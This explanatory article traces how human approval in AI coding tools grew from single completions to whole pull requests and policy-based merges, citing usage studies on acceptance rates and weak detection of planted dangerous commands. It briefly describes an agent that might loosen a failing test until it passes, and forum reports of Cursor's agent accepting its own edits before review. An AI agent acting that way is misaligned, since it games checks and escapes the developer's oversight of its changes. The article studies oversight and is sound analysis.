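# How the unit of human approval grew in AI coding tools, from single lines to whole pull requests

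## What an approval covers and how to measure the inspection behind it

AI coding tools write or change software on a developer's behalf, and nearly all of them leave it to a person to accept or reject something they propose. The unit of approval is whatever one such decision covers. In 2021 it was usually a line of code or a short function. By late 2026 some teams instead approved a written rule, which an automated system applied to each change. An obvious worry is that people have looked less closely at each line as the unit has grown. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell these tools.

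### One feature through four tools

Suppose an online shop wants a box on its order form where a customer can leave a note for the courier. Software is written as text, called code, that is stored in many files. This small feature might need 60 new lines of code across four files. One file draws the box on the screen, another limits the note to 200 characters, another stores the note with the order, and the last holds a test, a short program that checks whether the rest works. The shop and its numbers are fictional, but the tools are real.

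With inline completion, the developer writes the feature herself and gets suggestions at the cursor. GitHub, which hosts the code of many software projects, released a preview of its tool Copilot in June 2021 and described it as "suggesting whole lines or entire functions" (GitHub, 2021). The proposed code appears as dimmed text. According to Microsoft, pressing Tab accepts it and typing on rejects it. The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also describes how to accept part of it. At two or three lines a time, the courier note takes her about 25 decisions, and for each one she is already looking at the right spot in the file.

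In 2024 code editors began to let her request the whole feature in a sentence. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, released Composer, which its *Changelog* calls an "experimental multi-file editing feature". Composer was out by July 2024, when Cursor's *Copilot++ Chunked Streaming (beta), Composer improvements* (2024) listed fixes to it. GitHub (2024) announced a preview of the same idea for Copilot on 29 October. The developer now reviews a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds and removes, usually with additions in green and removals in red. Each contiguous piece of a diff is a hunk. *Introducing Copilot Edits (preview)* (Nikolic, 2024) explained that she chose which files Copilot could change and could accept or discard each edit. Microsoft describes buttons that act on one hunk, one file or all the changes at once. She can therefore make a dozen decisions about the 60 lines,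 or only one.

The next tool works while she does something else, and describing it takes a few more terms. Developers on a team each edit their own copy of the project, and adding a change to the shared copy is called merging. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change. It shows the diff, and colleagues can comment on it and approve it, a process called code review. Many teams also use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits them, runs commands and repeats these steps until it judges the task done.

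GitHub put such an agent into public preview on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it a written request, and it works in a cloud environment, runs the tests, and then "it'll tag you for review" (GitHub, 2025). All paying Copilot subscribers had access from 25 September (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025). For the courier note, she makes one decision about 60 lines she has never seen before.

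Under the last arrangement, the team decides what needs human approval before the feature is written. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, launched a beta of Claude Ship in November 2026. Its Claude Approvals component applies an approval policy, which Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes as a file that the team writes and stores with its code. Each rule in the file names the parts of the project it covers and can set conditions, such as the number of lines changed or a pass from Anthropic's automated Code Review. Someone at the shop may have written a month ago that changes of under 100 lines to the order form need no human approval once Code Review passes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documentation, if a rule requires no human approval, a bot's pull request can merge without anyone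 having looked at it. In that case, the courier note goes live and the developer learns of it from customers.

### Three gates

The story of the courier note combines three decisions that are better kept separate. A person can refuse to let code into her own files (the file gate), refuse to let an agent take an action (the action gate), or refuse to let code into the shared project (the merge gate). Microsoft draws part of this distinction in VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, where reviewing files before integrating them and confirming an agent's actions are separate controls. The unit of approval grew at each gate, on different dates and in different ways.

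File-level approvals grew to cover more in 2024, and the default changed at around the same time. A completion enters the developer's file only if she accepts it, whereas an agent's edit is in the file before she looks. Cursor (2024) listed "Agent auto-saves changes to disk" among the improvements of 17 December. VS Code works the same way, according to its *Review and revert agent changes*. Pending edits are already on disk, so running the program runs the new code, and the Keep button only clears the "pending" mark. Not everyone will know this, and a Microsoft lesson for learners, VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, gives the opposite account, in which nothing is saved until the person accepts. The list of pending edits also leaves out whatever an agent changed by running commands, so a developer can press Keep on every item and still miss part of the work.

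The action gate exists because agents do more than edit text. A command can delete a folder or send data to another machine, and VS Code's checkpoints, which restore files to an earlier state, do not reverse completed commands, network requests or deployments. At the file gate, a user can reject an edit after it is made with little harm, but at the action gate they have to reject a command before it runs. Claude Code's original default was therefore to show a permission prompt, which asks whether it may take one action, for every file write and shell command, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported.

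Tools then let people stop approving each action. Cursor's December 2024 release included a "Yolo Mode" in which the agent runs terminal commands without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from 14 August 2026 new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans start in a mode where a classifier model, instead of the user, allows or blocks each action. Claude Code goes back to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Otherwise, a single choice of mode, often just the default, covers hours of work.

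At the merge gate, by contrast, the unit was large from the start. GitHub has had pull requests since 2008, and GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* describes a time when the merge button would not light up without another developer's approval. On GitHub today that approval is an optional branch rule, and Anthropic's documentation lists several ways for a pull request to merge when only its author has seen it. Since 2025, the author may be a background agent instead of a developer. A developer who uses completions judges each piece of the courier note as it enters her file, and then, on many teams, a colleague reads the pull request. When a background agent writes the note, nobody is at the file gate, because the agent works on its own copy in the cloud. The reading at the merge then has to cover what both readings covered before. The project's existing protections still apply to the agent,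 as GitHub pointed out at the launch, but they were designed for authors who had already checked the code.

Only in 2026, with approval policies, did the unit at the merge gate itself get bigger.

| Stage | Year | Example | Unit | What the person sees | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File gate: inline completion | 2021 | GitHub Copilot | A line, up to a whole function | Dimmed text at the cursor | The suggestion disappears as she types on |
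| File gate: multi-file edit | 2024 | Cursor Composer, Copilot Edits | A hunk, a file, or all the edits | Added and removed lines, in place | In current VS Code, the edits stay in her files as "pending" |
| Action gate: permission prompt | Until August 2026 on most plans | Claude Code | One command or file write | The proposed action | The action does not run |
| Action gate: automatic check | August 2026 | Claude Code's auto mode | A whole session | Nothing, unless the classifier blocks something | The agent carries on |
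| Merge gate: background agent | 2025 | Copilot coding agent | One pull request | The diff and the agent's session logs | The pull request stays unmerged |
| Merge gate: approval policy | 2026 | Claude Approvals | Every change that fits a rule | The policy file, plus a check and a comment on each pull request | A change can merge unread, where the policy requires nobody |

The right-hand column, which shows what happens if the person does nothing, matters at least as much as the unit. Doing nothing rejects an inline completion or a permission prompt, but it approves changes under pending edits, auto mode or a policy that requires no reviewer, so a person who is tired or on holiday approves everything.

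### What to count

The size of a unit is the number of lines its diff adds or removes. It measures how much there is to read but indicates very little about the danger. A one-line command can wipe a disk, and 400 lines of sample test data can be harmless.

The number of decisions a person makes each day matters because attention runs out. Anthropic says permission prompts require "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. The resulting decline in attention is usually called approval fatigue.

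The acceptance rate is the share of proposed units that people accept. A company can compute it from its own logs, but the rate alone doesn't show how well people inspect what they approve. Suppose that a share *p* of proposals is bad, and that people catch a share *d* of the bad ones and never reject a good one. They then reject a share *p* × *d* of all proposals. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so under these assumptions *p* × *d* is 3%. That could mean that 3% of the requests are bad and users stop all of them, or that 30% are bad and users stop one in ten. Real users also reject good proposals because they wanted something else, which makes the rate harder to interpret. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

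Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which proposals were bad. The detection rate, the *d* above, is the share of faulty or dangerous units that the approver catches, and the cleanest way to measure it is to plant faults. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. Ordinary users may well catch more, because the testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing the prompts. Still, unlike the 97% figure, this result measures what people miss. Outside experiments, the nearest substitute is the revert rate, the share of merged changes that a team later undoes, but it includes only faults that somebody noticed.

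Inspection time per line is the time a person spends examining a unit divided by the number of lines in it. Click logs don't record it, and teams tend to track related measures instead. For example, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) lists human approvals per pull request, human comments, and how long a pull request waits for a person. Waiting time is a poor measure of inspection time because a pull request can wait six hours and then be read for two minutes.

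### The claim in symbols

If a person spends *t* seconds on a unit of *s* lines, inspection time per line is *t*/*s*. Suppose a developer spends 20 seconds on a 10-line completion, or 2 seconds a line. If she also spends 20 seconds on a 400-line pull request, each line gets a twentieth of a second. The unit is 40 times larger and the time per line is 40 times shorter, which is the strict version of the claim that oversight weakens in proportion to size. She would need more than 13 minutes to maintain 2 seconds a line. If she spends two minutes, she works six times as long as she did on the completion but gives each line about a seventh as much time.

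The formula *t* = *c* × *s*^*b* covers all these cases, where *t* is time, *s* is size, *c* is a constant, and *b* describes how time responds to size. The strict claim is that *b* is 0. If *b* is 1, time grows in proportion to size and inspection doesn't weaken. The two-minute reader has a *b* of roughly 0.5. Evidence of a value around there would refute the strict claim, but the worry behind it would mostly remain.

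The size of the approved unit is easy to confuse with the total volume of code. A developer who has one hour a day to review 600 lines has 6 seconds per line, whether the lines arrive as 60 small units or two big ones. If the tools write 6,000 lines, she has 0.6 seconds per line. Tools with bigger units also produce more code, so a fall in *t*/*s* over the years doesn't by itself show that the bigger unit caused it.

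Osmani (2026) noted in *Agentic Code Review* that an agent produces a thousand lines in less time than he needs to read a paragraph, while human reading speed hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that code output per Anthropic engineer had grown 200% in a year. If review hours stay the same, that tripled output leaves a third of the time for each line. Customers told Anthropic that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads", though the company reported this while announcing its own code review product.

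*t*/*s* also has limits as a measure of inspection. A developer may skip the diff, run the program, type a 300-character courier note into the box and learn more than someone who read the diff. When a policy approves a change, *t* for that change is zero. Even if we count the time spent writing the policy, it is divided among all the lines the policy ever lets through, so the ratio falls towards zero whether the policy is good or bad.

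Wang's post, which Osmani co-wrote, rejects the measure. It calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, should catch it. On that view, the time per line can fall to zero without loss as long as tests and automated reviewers catch what the person used to catch. The Claude Code team adds the condition that reverts and incidents must not rise, which outsiders can at least hold it to. If they do rise, then by the team's own account it has moved human time rather than saved it.

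## Inline completions: accepting one line, then several

A developer can read an inline completion before it enters her file, which makes it a good baseline for the larger units of approval. Two groups of researchers recorded programmers using Copilot to see what they did before and after pressing Tab, and several companies have published counts from their logs.

### How the grey text comes and goes

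*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot as it worked in August 2022. When the developer pauses, Copilot sends a language model part of the code she has written so far, called the prompt, and the model returns a likely continuation. The editor displays this as grey text, which she can accept with Tab, type over, or dismiss with Escape. She can also use a shortcut to flip through up to three alternatives.

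Suppose she is writing the check that limits the courier note to 200 characters. She types the beginning of the condition, and the grey text offers the rest of it plus a line that returns an error message. If she likes the condition but not the message, VS Code lets her accept the suggestion a word at a time and stop before the message. Some people instead accept the whole suggestion and delete what they don't want. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched a programmer who wanted one short function call and got a large block of code. The programmer exclaimed "that's way more than what I needed!" and deleted everything except the first line.

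The grey text was never in the file, so a developer who rejects it has no code to remove, and no program has run with it. Reading it still takes attention. One participant in the study by Barke and colleagues felt "compelled to read" the suggestions, and three of the 20 had switched Copilot off before the study, partly because the constant suggestions distracted them.

Most of the filtering happens before the developer sees a suggestion. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks. On average, the software identified 13,085 moments per person when a suggestion might be appropriate, for example because the cursor was not in the middle of a word. It displayed 1,872 suggestions, and the developer accepted 504. Per hour of active coding, the developer saw about 23 suggestions and accepted six, which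 is one decision every two to three minutes.

### What the acceptance rate measured

Those 504 acceptances out of 1,872 give the 27% rate that Ziegler and colleagues reported. The researchers, who all worked at GitHub, wanted to know which number in the logs best reflected how productive people felt. In early 2022, GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the free preview, asking them to agree or disagree with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The researchers averaged each person's answers into one score and matched the scores to the logs.

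Besides acceptance, they tested persistence, the share of accepted completions still in the file and unchanged after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes or ten minutes. A looser version allowed some editing, as long as the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, stayed under 33%. They had good reason to expect persistence to do well, because a developer who accepts a wrong suggestion and later deletes it loses time on both steps.

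Acceptance had a correlation of 0.24 with the productivity score, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was only 0.06 for the share of accepted completions that survived unchanged for 30 seconds, and zero for the share that survived ten minutes. The GitHub team explained this by saying that "coding is not typing", since a suggestion that gives the developer something to tinker with may help more than a correct but obvious line.

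Some of the gap comes from how persistence is calculated. It is measured only over accepted completions, so somebody who accepts one suggestion a month and never edits it scores 100%. Dividing the surviving completions by all the suggestions shown raised the correlations after 30 seconds to 0.21 for unchanged code and 0.23 for mostly unchanged code. These are almost level with acceptance, so its advantage is smaller than it first appears. A correlation of 0.24 also accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how productive people said they felt.

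Acceptance rates don't measure how carefully developers review suggestions. The GitHub team pointed out that a developer with a faulty Tab key who accidentally accepted 80% of suggestions wouldn't be especially productive. They also warned that a company could raise the rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other. The rate therefore depends on the size of the unit being approved, even if neither the code nor the person changes. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (Nettur, Karpurapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study by Mozannar's group, with data from 535 programmers, which found that using acceptance to decide which suggestions to display can lead to worse suggestions.

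The time of day doesn't seem to make people much less careful about accepting suggestions, at least at this size. In the logs, American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. People may accept more when they are tired or relaxed, but when the researchers modelled the effect, the hour itself mattered very little, and people accepted fewer suggestions when they worked outside their own usual times.

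The persistence of accepted code is better evidence of inspection than of productivity. Of the 504 completions that the average user accepted, 241 were unchanged ten minutes later, and 382 were at least mostly unchanged. Developers had therefore returned to more than half of the completions, if only to rename a variable. For the rest, the log doesn't show whether the developer read and liked the code or never looked at it again.

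Red Hat and IBM took the idea further with a tool for Ansible, a language that administrators use to automate the set-up of computers. The user describes a task in a few words and presses Enter, and the tool, Ansible Lightspeed, proposes the code for it, six lines on average. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, examined 62,099 suggestions to 3,910 people who had come back to the tool after their first day. These users accepted 65.9% of them. The researchers then looked at what happened to the accepted ones:

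| After acceptance | Suggestions | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Less than half edited | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Less than half edited, but the user changed the module | 306 | 0.7% |
| Half or more edited | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted | 7,436 | 18.2% |

The module determines which action an Ansible task performs, so a user who replaces it has rejected the core of the suggestion. Sahoo and colleagues' stricter measure, "strong acceptance", counts only the first two rows. This lowers the rate from 65.9% to 49.1%, so about a quarter of the acceptances were not approvals in any useful sense.

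The researchers offer two possible explanations for the deletions. People may have found grey text hard to review, so they accepted it to see it properly and then deleted it. Or they may have been trying out different descriptions and discarding the answers. The logs don't show which explanation is correct, but if it's the first, many people were pressing Tab just to get a better look at the suggestion.

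The business-data company ZoomInfo measured acceptance by line as well as by suggestion. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the company's developers, more than 400 of them, accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines. Suggestions averaged 2.8 lines, so each acceptance must have added fewer than two lines on average. Either developers rejected longer suggestions more often, or they accepted parts of suggestions, which the company counted as full acceptances. In both cases, the 33% rate overstates how much of the suggested code developers accepted.

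ZoomInfo published its figures in January 2025, but they come from 26 days in November and December 2024. *Sea Change in Software Development*, a 2023 analysis of Copilot's logs, gave an average acceptance rate of 30% and took it to represent "real productivity gains". Nettur and colleagues also reported a rate of about 30% for Accenture's developers. As late as July 2026, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) still cited an average of 33% at one firm, and noted that researchers had not agreed on a standard measure of productivity for these tools. The figure of "about a third" therefore describes the models and habits of 2022 to 2024, and should not be taken as the rate for current completions.

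The ZoomInfo team wondered why acceptance rates at different companies were so similar. One possible reason, which none of these studies tested, is that vendors adjust when suggestions appear. A tool that withholds low-confidence suggestions will have a higher acceptance rate with the same users.

### Where the checking happens

Barke and colleagues asked 20 people, 15 from universities and five from industry, to spend 20 to 40 minutes on a programming task and talk through what they were doing. They found two ways of working with Copilot, which they named acceleration and exploration.

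In acceleration, the programmer already knows what the next piece of code should be and uses Copilot only to save typing. People in this mode accepted short suggestions in a fraction of a second, without reading them word by word. They looked for a few expected features, such as a particular function name or a loop, and compared the shape of the suggestion to the one they had in mind. One participant said they trusted a suggestion more the closer it came to "the mental image I hold in my head".

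A glance of this kind can be an effective check because the reviewer already has an answer to compare with. One participant accepted a call to a function named "handshake", found that no such function existed and corrected the name, apparently without losing focus. Another noticed that Copilot's code handled only one of two cases and went back to deal with the other.

In exploration, the programmer doesn't know how to proceed. She might describe the goal in a comment, open a panel with up to ten alternative suggestions, read several of them, copy the parts she likes and run the result. Although exploration is slower and looks more careful, she has no mental image to check the code against, and some participants in the study relied on questionable substitutes. Several took it as a good sign when the same function appeared in many of the alternatives. One trusted a method from an unfamiliar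 library because Copilot seemed to have "seen this pattern enough". Another studied the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest.

Longer review doesn't necessarily mean better oversight. A developer may catch more errors in a second spent on a line she had already planned than in a minute spent on one she couldn't have written. With completions, people mostly did the planning themselves, at least for the parts they moved through quickly, so a short look was often enough.

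Mozannar and colleagues gave 21 people at Microsoft, where most of the research team worked, a programming task of up to 20 minutes with Copilot. Each participant then watched a recording of their session and labelled each part with one of 12 activities, such as "writing new functionality" or "thinking/verifying suggestion". Verifying suggestions took the most time, an average of 22.4% of the session, compared with 14.1% for writing new code. Verifying and editing suggestions together took about a third of the session.

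The paper's data also show that most rejections involved no judgment of the code. When Copilot users were verifying a suggestion, they accepted it 80% of the time. When suggestions appeared while they were writing new code, they accepted 7% and usually rejected the rest by continuing to type. The overall acceptance rate of 34% therefore combines suggestions that people judged with suggestions they barely noticed, so users did not examine and turn down all of the other 66%.

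People also accepted code before they had checked it. Participants labelled 61 moments with the study's term for this, "deferring thought", and accepted 98% of the suggestions at those moments. Sometimes they wanted to see the code in its normal colouring instead of grey, and sometimes the suggestion made no sense alone. In one example from the paper, Copilot writes a program for logistic regression, a statistical method, one line at a time. An early line calls a function named "cost", which Copilot doesn't suggest until a few lines later. The programmer can't judge that line until the others have arrived, so she accepts them all and reads them together.

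That is a reason not to assume that the smallest unit always gets the best review. A line can be too small to be right or wrong on its own. If the courier note's first suggested line stores the text with a function that the tool has not written yet, the developer's approval means very little, however long she looks at it.

Immediately after accepting suggestions on trust, participants went back and verified 53% of them. They edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted on trust, against 18% of those they had checked first. Suggestions in the two groups were about equally long, at 76 and 69 characters, so length does not explain why people put off checking. All of these suggestions were short, so the result can't be generalized to a 400-line diff.

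Researchers miss much of this work if they time only from when a suggestion appears to when the user presses Tab. For deferred suggestions, including the checking that came afterwards raised the average time from 3.3 seconds to 15.2. The median, which a few very long checks can't distort, rose from 2 seconds to 6.5. For suggestions that people verified before accepting, the average rose from 4 seconds to 7.

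Seven seconds to inspect 69 characters is about a tenth of a second per character. If the courier note's 60 lines average 35 characters, checking the whole feature at that pace would take about three and a half minutes, spread over small pieces that the developer was already thinking about. This estimate is rough because it averages 21 people with very uneven habits, most of whom were writing Python on a set task and 11 of whom had never used Copilot before. It still gives a baseline for judging how closely people inspect the larger units that came later.

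Neither Barke's group nor Mozannar's planted faults in the suggestions, so neither study can give a detection rate. Six of the 21 participants in the Microsoft study agreed that they were concerned about the quality of their code when they used Copilot, and one worried that bugs could "go unnoticed". The researchers did not check afterwards how many bugs participants had missed.

Eye tracking is another way to measure inspection. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) compared programmers using Copilot with programmers in human pairs, where a driver types while a navigator watches and comments. The average number of fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot, was 2.10 with Copilot, 2.38 for drivers and 2.33 for navigators. The differences were statistically significant, and the study concluded that programmers "direct less visual attention" to Copilot's code.

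The gap is only about 10 to 12%, and fewer fixations needn't mean worse checking. Someone comparing a suggestion with a line she already has in mind needs fewer looks than someone following a colleague's reasoning. Still, people were already looking a little less at machine-written code, as the worry about oversight would predict, when they were approving only a few lines at a time and not yet whole features.

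### From one line to several

Copilot could suggest whole functions from the start, but the first version of CodeCompose, Meta's internal tool, completed only the current line. Its later history therefore shows unusually clearly how the unit of approval grew. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reported that Meta had made the tool available to 16,000 developers and displayed 4.5 million suggestions, which supplied 8% of its users' code.

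Meta then extended the suggestions to several lines. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem this caused. A single-line suggestion can appear at the end of what the developer is typing without moving anything. A multi-line suggestion pushes the code below it down the screen, and when the suggestion disappears, the code jumps back up. Early users called the effect "jarring", and one complained that the moving code made them look away from the current line to work out what had happened. According to the paper, developers also had to review a mixture of code they trusted, because they had written it, and code they still needed to verify.

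Barke's participants had said much the same about Copilot. One got a 16-line suggestion, looked at it for four seconds and said "Oh God, no." Another said that a single line only meant transmitting a finished thought to the keyboard, while a few extra lines meant stopping to read and decide. Long suggestions pulled people out of acceleration, the mode in which they quickly check code against a plan, and into reading code they hadn't written.

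Meta's solution depends on scope, the block of code that a line belongs to, such as the body of one function. CodeCompose now offers several lines only when the cursor is at the end of the innermost block, and cuts the suggestion off where that block ends. Any code pushed down the screen then belongs to an outer block, which the developer probably isn't thinking about. In the courier note, she could get the rest of the function that checks the length, but not the next function as well. The rule also limits what she has to judge to one unit of meaning, which is close to what Barke's participants had asked for.

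Speed was the other obstacle. A long suggestion took two seconds to generate, and by then many developers had kept typing. Meta cut the median time to 750 milliseconds and added a small spinning symbol to show that a suggestion was being generated.

Meta tested each change by giving it to half of the developers in the experiment and comparing them with the other half. Multi-line suggestions eventually made up 16% of the suggestions shown but 42% of the characters developers accepted. The share of keystrokes the tool saved rose from 9% to 17%, though part of that gain came from a better model Meta introduced in the meantime. Fewer than 1% of engineers turned multi-line suggestions off.

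Developers accepted single-line and multi-line suggestions at the same rate, 29%. Together with the 16% and 42% figures, this implies that an accepted multi-line suggestion was, on average, nearly four times as long in characters as an accepted single line.

Dunay and colleagues presented this as good news, since longer suggestions are harder to get right and developers liked them equally well. Another possibility is that developers gave a block of code the same quick glance that they had given a line. Data on how long they spent checking suggestions would settle the question, but the paper reports none. The team monitored the acceptance rate during the release partly because reading several lines takes more mental effort, but an unchanged rate can't show that people made that effort. One user reported that multi-line suggestions were rarely useful and "cause issues if I accidentally accept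 them".

Meta showed long suggestions only where the block was nearly complete or just beginning and the developer had usually named the function, so the model may have been right more often there. The tool's speed also affected the acceptance rate. In one experiment, faster responses led to 26% more suggestions shown and 17% more accepted, but lowered the acceptance rate by 1%, probably because the additional suggestions appeared when people were unlikely to want one.

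Other tools show no sign that people are more reluctant to accept longer suggestions. The Google figures below come from Sahoo and colleagues' comparison.

| Tool | Size of suggestion | Accepted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's internal tool | One line | 25% | Sahoo and colleagues |
| Google's internal tool | Several lines | 34% | Sahoo and colleagues |
| CodeCompose | One line | 29% | Dunay and colleagues |
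| CodeCompose | Several lines | 29% | Dunay and colleagues |
| Copilot at ZoomInfo | 2.8 lines on average | 33% | Bakal and colleagues |
| Ansible Lightspeed | 6.1 lines on average | 65.9% | Sahoo and colleagues |

The rows differ in users, languages and counting rules, so the table can't show a trend. Google filtered its longer suggestions heavily, and they saved only 0.6% of keystrokes. Ansible Lightspeed had the longest suggestions and by far the highest acceptance rate, but its users had just typed a description of what they wanted, while Copilot and CodeCompose mostly make suggestions nobody has asked for. That difference may matter more than length. ZoomInfo's line counts are the only evidence here that people might favour shorter suggestions, and partial acceptances could also explain those counts.

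### Changing code that is already there

All the measurements so far concern new code at the cursor. Some editors now also suggest changes to existing code. Cursor's Tab feature predicts the developer's next edit and shows it as a small diff. After she accepts it, Tab can take her to the predicted location of the following edit. Copilot has a similar feature called next edit suggestions.

If the shop decides to raise the courier note's limit from 200 characters to 300, the developer changes the number in the length check. The tool then proposes a change to the error message further down the file, which still gives customers the old limit of 200. She presses Tab to go there and Tab again to accept.

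This is quick, and for a mechanical follow-up like the error message she knows what to expect, so a glance will probably do. But judging a replacement differs from judging an addition, because she has to read two versions and understand what the old one was for. Besides adding something wrong, a bad replacement can remove something that worked, such as a check for empty notes that looked redundant. It may also be in a part of the file that a colleague wrote and she has never read, so she has no mental image to compare it with.

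Rejecting an edit still takes no work, because the old code stays until she accepts the new. But Tab both moves her to the next edit and approves it, so she can press it repeatedly and accept several changes faster than she would have read them. She also sees only the edits the tool proposes. If the limit of 200 appears in four places and the tool finds three, she can judge all three suggestions correctly and still leave the fourth wrong.

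## Multi-file edits in the editor: accepting a whole diff

With next-edit prediction, a developer still judges one change at a time. A multi-file editing tool makes all the changes a request calls for, then shows her the result.

### From Composer to agent mode

Cursor says that when Composer arrived in version 0.37, users had to turn it on in the settings and press Cmd+I to open it. GitHub recommended Copilot Edits for "large changes across multiple files" and gave the example of adding a navigation bar to every page. The edits appeared directly in the developer's files, so she could review them "with the full context of the surrounding code".

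Copilot Edits worked from a list of files that the developer chose. Agent mode made the list unnecessary because Copilot finds the relevant files itself. GitHub (2025) introduced agent mode in February 2025 in VS Code Insiders, the test version of the editor, and announced on 6 March that it was starting to reach the ordinary version. Within a few months, the choice of which files to change had passed from Copilot users to the tool. In agent mode, developers learn which files are affected only after Copilot has edited them, whereas the list had told them beforehand where changes could appear.

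According to Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, version 2.0 reuses the name Composer for a model and lets up to eight agents work on one request at the same time, each in its own copy of the code.

### Keep, undo and restore

In VS Code today, the chat panel lists the files that changed. Opening a file shows its edits in the text, and arrows move from one edit to the next. After each Keep or Undo, the editor jumps to the next pending edit. In Visual Studio, a separate Microsoft editor, Tab accepts an edit and Alt+Delete rejects it, according to Microsoft.

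GitHub introduced the labels Keep and Undo in March 2025, "to better reflect what's happening". Pending edits are already in the file, but an Accept button suggests that they have yet to be added.

Writing the edits first lets the developer try them before she decides. She can open the order form, type a long courier note and see whether the shop cuts it off at 200 characters, which she couldn't do with dimmed text. But the rest of the project uses the edits too. If she sends the agent a second request, it builds on code she hasn't judged yet. If she later undoes an early edit, she may remove something the newer code needs.

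The "pending" mark can also disappear without the developer reading the edit. Most teams record versions of a project with Git, and a developer "stages" the changes she wants in the next version. According to VS Code, staging a change automatically keeps its pending edits, so a developer who stages everything also approves the edits she hasn't read. In an older type of session, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, a setting keeps all pending edits after a delay unless she stops the countdown. Sessions in the editor window that run Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex as the agent have no Keep and Undo buttons. She compares diffs of changes that are already in her files, and has to reverse any she rejects some other way.

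VS Code offers several ways to take back an agent's work, and they remove different amounts of it:

| Control | What it reverses |
|---|---|
| Undo | One edit, one file or all pending edits, while the conversation with the agent stays as it is |
| Edit an earlier request | The file changes from that request and every later one, after which the agent starts again from the new wording |
| Restore Checkpoint | Everything since a chosen request in the affected files, along with the later conversation |
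| Discard in source control | Selected changes, in folders that use Git |

Checkpoints came to VS Code in its July 2025 release, which GitHub (2025) announced in August. The editor saves one before each request, not before each edit. If one request produces 14 edits, restoring the checkpoint undoes all 14, so users have less precise control as requests get bigger.

These controls are useful only if the list of pending edits is complete, and some Cursor users have reported that it wasn't. In *Cursor Keeps Auto-Accepting Its Own Changes*, a user wrote on the company's forum that the agent had accepted some of its own edits before he could reject them. He could find them with Git, but not if he already had other uncommitted changes in the same files. *Rejecting a single edit rejects ALL edits of that file* describes the opposite fault, in which undoing the latest edit also discarded all the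 earlier ones. Another user, in *Cursor auto-accepted changes without my review on 2.6.19*, found that edits in some of his projects were missing from the review panel. These reports don't show how common the faults are, but a person who relies on the panel can't easily notice when an edit is missing.

### What a finished diff leaves out

A diff shows the difference between the old and new files, but not the edits in between. Suppose the agent writes the 200-character check and a test for it, and the test fails. The agent can correct the check or loosen the test until it passes. Either way, the developer sees a check and a passing test. If she had seen the edits in order, she would know which one to distrust. The chat panel records the agent's steps, but she has to scroll back and match them to the diff herself.

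The diff also omits the alternatives the agent dropped. With inline completions, she could flip through up to three suggestions. An agent might first store the note in the order's address field, run into a problem, and then give the note its own field. She sees only the final version and doesn't learn there was a choice. Cursor's parallel agents let her see alternatives again, but she may then have eight diffs to read.

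Unchanged code is probably the hardest of these gaps to notice. Reviewing in place shows her the lines around each edit, which was GitHub's argument for it, but the code that depends on an edit is often in a file the agent never opened. If the program that prints parcel labels has room for only 150 characters, a 200-character note will run off the label. That program didn't change, so it won't appear in the diff, and she will catch the problem only if she remembers the label.

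Reviewing a diff depends partly on what the developer remembers about the project. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, quotes a programmer who knew that one odd-looking line had to stay because it handled an old case, but "the model doesn't know the data". A reviewer without his experience might take the line's deletion for tidying up.

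### How closely developers looked

METR's study is one of three that recorded what people did with edits of this size. All three ran in the first half of 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so their results on how often agents fail are out of date. Their results on how people check edits may be less dated, though developers could well read less now if agents are right more often.

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent for about an hour each. The participants chose real bugs and feature requests, known as issues, in open-source projects to which they had already contributed. They worked on 33 issues and sent the agent 269 requests. Only three had used Cursor before, and the researchers, also from Microsoft, told everyone to rely on the AI and make only small changes by hand. The recordings show how people responded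 to the agent's work:

| What participants did | How often |
|---|---|
| Followed the agent live | 95% of responses that changed code |
| Reviewed the diff | 67% of responses that changed code |
| Read the agent's explanation | 31% of responses that changed code |
| Rejected the code | 10% of the times the agent changed code |
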